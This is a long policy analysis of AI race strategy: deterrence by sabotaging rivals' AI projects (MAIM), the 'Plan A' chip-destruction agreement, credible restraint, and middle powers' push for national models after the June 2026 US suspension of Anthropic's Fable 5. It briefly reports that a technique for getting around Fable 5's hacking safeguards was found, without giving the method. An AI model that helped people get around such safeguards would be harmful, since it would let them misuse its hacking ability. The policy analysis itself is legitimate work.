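Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, the launch of a weapon. AI improves in small steps, and a leader could take one after another without any of them seeming to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a trigger they call an intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists people. Delaney considers even this line fuzzy. Amodei thinks this kind of self-acceleration has already begun, but people still direct much of the work. If their share shrinks gradually, a recursion will have no clear starting date.

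The line may not have to be exact. Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot them down, yet it is probably more cautious than it would be if nobody ever responded. Early, mild sabotage could also show a leader where the line is, but the leader might mistake it for ordinary spying or an attempt to slow down a competitor, and carry on.

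Delaney combines these doubts into a rough estimate, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, but raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result only to 39%.

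### Does the deterring state need a frontier model?

To deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, a state needs good spies, the ability to disrupt a large project, and enough military power to discourage retaliation. None of these requires an AI company near the frontier. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models.

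A close follower has less reason to threaten sabotage. The danger to China comes from the capability gap, so China may see no need for sabotage if it expects to keep up or to steal what it can't build. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a model is arguably a form of MAIM, because theft narrows the gap.

Sabotage by a close follower is also harder to present as self-defence. If China delayed American companies by six months while its own continued, it could take the lead. Delaney thinks that sabotage while racing would probably provoke escalation, whereas an offer by China to slow its own development too would make the United States more willing to negotiate. Only a country with a frontier programme can make that offer.

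Capable models could also help a state carry out cyberattacks or judge how dangerous a rival's project is. This is a reason for states to have access to good AI, which is easier than developing frontier models themselves. Deterrence is therefore a much stronger argument for having strong states that can check a reckless leader than for adding frontier developers.

The threat can also protect a leader that pauses. MAIM is mutual, so if a Chinese company used an American pause to start a recursion, the United States could threaten to disrupt it. The leader could then pause for longer than its rivals need to catch up without giving up its safety, although it might lose first place. Deterrence could therefore loosen the limit that the margin argument describes, though this depends on the same uncertain links.

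MAIM is also narrower than the full counterweight argument. It concerns bids for dominance and loss of control over a superintelligence. A foreign government would probably not consider a company's release of a carelessly tested model worth a confrontation.

### A leader that hurries or hides

Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could instead respond to the threat by making sabotage harder. It would promise massive retaliation, protect data centres, and make it difficult for rivals to judge how far American AI has come. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. Delaney adds that a government expecting effective sabotage might do best not to race visibly, which leaves open racing in secret.

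Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret and heavily protected race would cause panic. They also argue that protecting data centres takes time and money that a leader would otherwise spend on progress. A leader would therefore find it hard to hide its work and move quickly at the same time. A leader that thinks superintelligence is years away has time to build defences, but one that thinks it is months away may try to finish before its rivals react, and testing is an obvious thing to cut.

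A follower can also act out of fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Even an unfounded fear that a rival could soon disable its nuclear weapons might make a state quick to strike in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking China.

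Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whatever doctrine states adopt. That is partly true, since rivals with poor information would be nervous under any doctrine. But a public doctrine of sabotage gives a leader another reason to keep its work secret, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder in the pacing game.

MAIM also conflicts with protecting models from theft. Delaney says that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. But a leader that wants a long lead to use for safety work needs that security.

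### A threat written into an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, sets out Plan A in full. Under its "mutually assured compute destruction", both countries accept in advance a threat to destroy chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, explains the arrangement. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres against the other, but each could destroy its own chips before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on smaller, agreed reserves, roughly in proportion to what they had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a further safeguard: American chips would keep working only while China sent encrypted permission.

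This plan fixes some of MAIM's weaknesses. Breaking the agreement is a clearer trigger than a gradual increase in automated research, inspectors watch the chips, and a state can destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. The United States would also know beforehand what it stood to lose. But the two governments must first agree to the plan, and each must put its most valuable equipment where the other can reach it. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

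The destruction also has to work when it is needed. The same author cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. By then both countries would have far more chips than at the start. Forethought argues that those chips could make the outcome much worse by allowing a sudden acceleration if AI would otherwise develop fairly slowly, with a 10% risk of human extinction, but could hardly make it worse if extinction was already 99% likely.

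According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would also let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. Inspections would cover all of these companies while the agreement held, but if it collapsed, more companies and countries would have the chips and software for a dangerously fast takeoff, as *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out.

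The deterrence requires only two countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives other governments roughly the role of observers. It calls their participation "a nice gesture", because in its view no other country can do much with AI.

### Reassuring a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether the leader could earn that trust. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. The leader could keep its lead and its security, and if this restraint reassured its rivals, it could pause without leaving its data centres open to attack.

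Patell and Guest consider two ways to make such a promise believable. The United States could give itself more to lose by breaking it, for example by publicly staking its reputation on it. Or it could make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult to carry out, even for a later government that wanted one. Delaney suggests writing a rule into American AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block any attempt to build a successor without the rule.

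Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to a credible American promise. First, breaking a promise might do a country great harm today but very little once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful. Second, even a sincere government can change its mind or lose an election. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. If China was sure that the United States would obtain decisive power and wanted to use it, the promise would probably not be enough.

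China is unlikely to be that sure. Suppose it sees an even chance that AI can give one country decisive power, an even chance that this country would be the United States, and an even chance that the United States would then use that power to destroy the Chinese state. The risk of destruction is then 12.5%. If U.S. restraint halved the last chance, the risk would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough that China would rather wait than start a war. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" raises the estimate.

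A Chinese government that expected American companies to lose control of their AI would have a reason to stop them even if it trusted every promise about how the United States would use it. To remove that reason, the United States would have to show that its companies were developing AI carefully.

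## National models of middle powers after the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models, and politicians in several countries concluded that their nations needed frontier models of their own. These countries are middle powers, meaning they are not the United States or China but can fund their own AI development. If they built frontier models, a leading developer would have more followers to consider before pausing.

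### The suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

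Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company objected that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

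The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the US government eased some of them on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic added filters against hacking requests and promised the government access to new models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

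Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The Moonshot* that the government wanted to stop the model for domestic security reasons and that export controls were the strongest tool it could use quickly. He doubts that the order was about American allies. On this account, the order was a safety measure, but allies experienced it as a cutoff, which gave them a reason to build competing models. A leader that holds back a model without warning its allies may therefore encourage new followers, even if its reasons are good.

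### The calls for national models

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected European reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nine days before the suspension, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

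In South Korea, experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) urged the country to develop its own foundation model and use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* describes similar discussions in India and Britain. It also notes that Upstage, the Korean AI company whose chief argues for sovereign AI, would profit if South Korea pursued it.

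European researchers disagreed about whether to respond by building models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint investment like the one that created the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment, backed by credible trade threats.

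### What a serious attempt would take

Leicht's argument for a national frontier model has two premises. The first is that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. The second is that no ally can rely on the United States for access to them. If both are true, he thinks a country that wants to be sovereign needs its own frontier system, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He thinks events increasingly support both premises, but he has doubts about each. Models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough, and agreements with the United States may hold.

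Leicht thinks no middle power could do this alone, because its capital markets are too small and American pressure would be too strong. He thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea might join later, but for now they probably expect to gain more from their own ties with Washington.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Leicht calls these figures educated guesses. Members would pay their full contributions on the first day and could not withdraw them. The money would fund a company organised like an existing frontier developer, with one representative from each government passing instructions to it. The estimated cost averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $700 billion that Brookings expects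 five American technology companies to invest in 2026. Brookings doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will change the strategic balance.

The project would also depend on the United States for chips and, at least initially, for the AI agents that write much of a modern developer's code. Leicht proposes that the coalition use the parts of the chip supply chain it controls as leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes high-speed memory, and Japan makes other equipment. The coalition could threaten to limit these supplies or, as a last resort, to sell some of them to China. This matters for a pause because much of the American lead comes from China's shortage of chips, so sales to China could shorten that lead before the coalition had trained a model.

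Leicht expects none of this to happen. He doubts that any treasury would now pay its share of a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. The United States could respond by imposing unrelated tariffs or sharing less intelligence. He estimates that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, and governments tend to recognise the need too late. He would prefer that the United States build the models and its allies supply equipment, data centres and manufacturing. He would support the larger project only if that arrangement failed and governments really wanted to pay.

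guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies that the allies should first pool their supply-chain leverage to bargain for access. The United States could still persuade members to leave one by one, as it could with Leicht's project, but the attempt would cost far less. If it failed to secure access, the same coalition could then build a model. The weakness of this plan, which guywj acknowledges, is that ASML's monopoly has so far attracted American pressure and given Europe almost no leverage.

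Predictions that a country can't catch up are sometimes wrong. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for national models. Its author took part in the decision not to fund a "BritGPT", but now worries that advice against national models resembles the World Bank's doubts about South Korea's steel industry, which later succeeded.

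### Where the national models stand

South Korea has also come closest in AI. Four companies released the weights of their newest models in July 2026 for a round of a national competition. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that models from two startups, Motif and Upstage, clearly outperformed models more than twice their size from teams backed by the country's large conglomerates.

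Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reported scores from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index on 13 August. Later that month, Money Today (2026) reported a score for Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4 but did not name the index version. The table combines these scores with the American and Chinese scores from yaroslavvb's comparison, which may use a slightly different version. All the scores predate a September revision of the index and cannot be compared with later ones.

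| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | 42 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | South Korea | 31 |

Money Today reports that Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 scored higher than any other models from outside the United States and China. So no French, Emirati, Japanese or Indian model on the index can have scored above 42 in late August. That includes Mistral's models, though many European politicians are counting on the French company. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

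Motif 3 scored only four points below China's GLM-5.2, a smaller gap than one would expect from the political debate. The American model GPT-5.4 had scored 51 in March, so Motif 3 was at least four months behind the United States when it came out.

Motif may find it hard to stay that close. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Followers may also find it harder to distil American models. *Dependence Day?*, by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, reports that Fable 5 automatically slowed down when users repeatedly tried to create a "student model" from it.

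### When a middle power would limit a pause

In the 2013 race model, the nearest follower usually limits how long the leader can slow down. If all American companies slowed down together, that follower would be China. A Korean or French model weaker than China's wouldn't normally shorten the time the American companies could take, but one that overtook China's could.

Even then, it would matter how much its owner minded losing, because in the model the leader's safety level can be no higher than the capability gap divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose China is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9, and an American ally is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4. China limits the leader to a safety level of 0.33, while the ally would allow 0.5, so China is the tighter constraint. But if suspensions like the one in June raised the ally's enmity to 0.7, the ally would limit the leader to 0.29 and become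 the tighter constraint. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the United States has a reason to treat allied developers well even if it cares only about its own room to pause.

A benchmark ranking can also be misleading about who would catch up first. In the interview, Leicht distinguishes "fast followers" that do all their own research and are a few months behind the leader from those that depend on seeing and copying what the leader does. Only the independent kind would keep up its speed during an American halt.

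In Gan's example, China is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. An independent allied project that was nine months behind, but advanced as fast as the leader had before the halt, would need only nine. It would therefore limit the length of an American halt more than China would, even while its models were still worse than China's.

No middle power is near that position today. A project on Leicht's scale might be, since it would aim to do its own research. But the United States would have more influence over an allied project than over a Chinese one, because the allied project would need American chips, and the American government could supply them on the condition that the project join the pause.

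### What a national model could add as a counterweight

Even if middle powers are too far behind to limit a leading developer's room to pause, they might still make it harder for that developer to be reckless. They could check its safety claims, take part in an agreement, or offer its customers an alternative. Most of these steps don't require a frontier model.

| Role | What a country needs | Does it need a frontier model? |
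|---|---|---|
| Checking the leader's safety claims | Skilled testers, and secure access before release | No |
| Having a voice in an agreement | Something the leading powers need | No, but having one would make the country harder to leave out |
| Replacing a provider for ordinary work | A capable model that the provider's government can't switch off | No |
| Replacing a provider for the hardest tasks | A model about as good as the leader's | Yes |

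Britain has no frontier model of its own, but its AI Security Institute already helps test other developers' models. It was one of several organisations that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In the June dispute, outside testers could have checked Anthropic's defence by giving the same task to several public models. Anthropic later did this itself, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that its tests showed the technique was not unique to Fable 5.

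A country that trained its own frontier model would learn more about dangers that arise during training. It could learn much of this from evaluators inside the leading companies, as Amodei proposes, for a tiny fraction of $500 billion. But the leader's government can withdraw that access. Read literally, an order against all foreign nationals would have covered British testers too. Leicht expects that countries will have to meet American security standards, including checks for ties to China, to get access to restricted models.

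A frontier model would help a middle power more in negotiating an agreement. Kumari warns that countries without control over advanced models, chips or computing power may have little say in the rules. The United States and China couldn't safely leave out a country that could overtake them during a pause. But building a frontier model is an expensive way to gain influence, and it adds another country that the negotiators would have to bring into the pause. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already have something to offer without a frontier model, because a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce if they reported or restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. It is uncertain whether they can turn this into influence, given what guywj says about ASML.

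Replacing a provider requires another model, but not always one of the best. Many of Fable 5's customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on those of other American companies. That wouldn't help if the American government restricted all of them, a possibility Fortune (2026) raises. Open-weight models are an obvious substitute, and the German Marshall Fund says the best Chinese ones reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told The Decoder that Europe needs several providers of its own because companies may stop releasing their weights.

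An alternative supplier protects customers better than it restrains the leader. As in the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, customers can punish a careless developer only if they notice the carelessness and have another supplier to switch to. A hospital that needs help with its records may find Motif 3 good enough. A company that depends on the best programming model may stay with a careless leader because the substitute scores 13 points lower. A developer that uses its strongest AI mainly for its own research also has less reason to worry about losing customers.

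In Nolan's article, Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, questions whether a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. She recommends smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. Her argument is persuasive for ordinary work. Leicht would answer that if a lead of several months lets its owner improve everything else faster, a model that always trails by that much won't protect a country.

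### How a distant follower can add risk

A developer too weak to limit the leader's pause can still make the world less safe, for example by releasing its model's weights. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone after the American order, but Motif could not do the same with Motif 3 because people may already have downloaded the weights.

For now the added danger from Motif 3 is probably small, because an attacker can download a stronger Chinese model. That would change if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best weights, perhaps as part of an agreement with the United States. The strongest open-weight model might then come from a country outside that agreement. Leicht raises a related objection to a publicly funded open-weight model that stays four months behind the frontier, which is that the United States would have four months to prepare its defences before every dangerous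 capability reached "every terrorist" and hostile state. The United States already faces a similar deadline from Chinese open-weight models, so an allied model would shorten it only if it were more capable than those models.

A project that starts late also has reasons to do less safety work. In Leicht's plan, costs rise with every month of delay, and the governments leave the company alone as much as possible so that it can move quickly. The suspension has already produced some political pressure to give safety less priority. Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity. This is one politician's remark, but it suggests that losing access can weaken support for caution in countries without a frontier model. There is no good evidence yet that Korean or European developers are less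 careful than American ones.

Finally, each additional frontier developer is another party that would have to cooperate in a pause. An allied project would be particularly hard to pause because several governments would have to agree to stop, and they would want results for the large sums they had spent. On the other hand, Leicht compares the project to an aircraft carrier, which governments fund for security and don't expect to earn money. A project funded this way wouldn't need constant revenue, so it could stop for a long time more easily than a private company could. It might then resemble the "cautious public entry" that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think can reduce risk, but only if the governments valued caution more than catching up.

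### Pooling effort with the leader

Leicht's preferred alternative is for middle powers to exchange computing power for access to American models. A middle power would let an American company build a large data centre on its territory, ideally about a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the company would promise to sell its models there whenever it sold them in the United States. Leicht favours contracts with companies over an agreement with the US government, which Washington might use as leverage in unrelated disputes. The companies would then have a financial reason to lobby against restrictions on the host country.

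Allied data centres would directly add only a little to the American lead. By IFP's estimates, doubling computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. If allied data centres gave American companies a quarter more computing power, the lead would grow by about one month, and Chinese distillation might erase half of that gain. Much of the new capacity would serve customers, although this could free chips elsewhere for research.

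Allies could do more to give the leader room to pause by helping to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance that includes Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India, already aims to secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI development. Allied governments could also contribute testers and safety researchers, which would help the leader make better use of any time it gained. And if they trusted their access to American models, they would have less reason to start a competing project whose developers might later refuse to pause.

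None of this makes the leader willing to use its margin for safety. American companies could use allied data centres to develop models faster, and allies that had made themselves dependent on American models would have little power to object. For the exchange to create more room for safety work, the allies would have to ask for safety terms, such as a right to test models before release, as well as access.

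The contracts would also have to specify what happens when a company or the American government stops a model for safety reasons. Leicht argues that the June suspension didn't violate equal access, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in every market. But the government at first allowed Mythos 5 to return only for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Before the suspension, institutions in about 15 countries had used an earlier Mythos model to look for security flaws, according to Fortune. If allies were guaranteed a place in the first group to regain access, the United States could hold back a dangerous model with less risk of persuading them to build their own.
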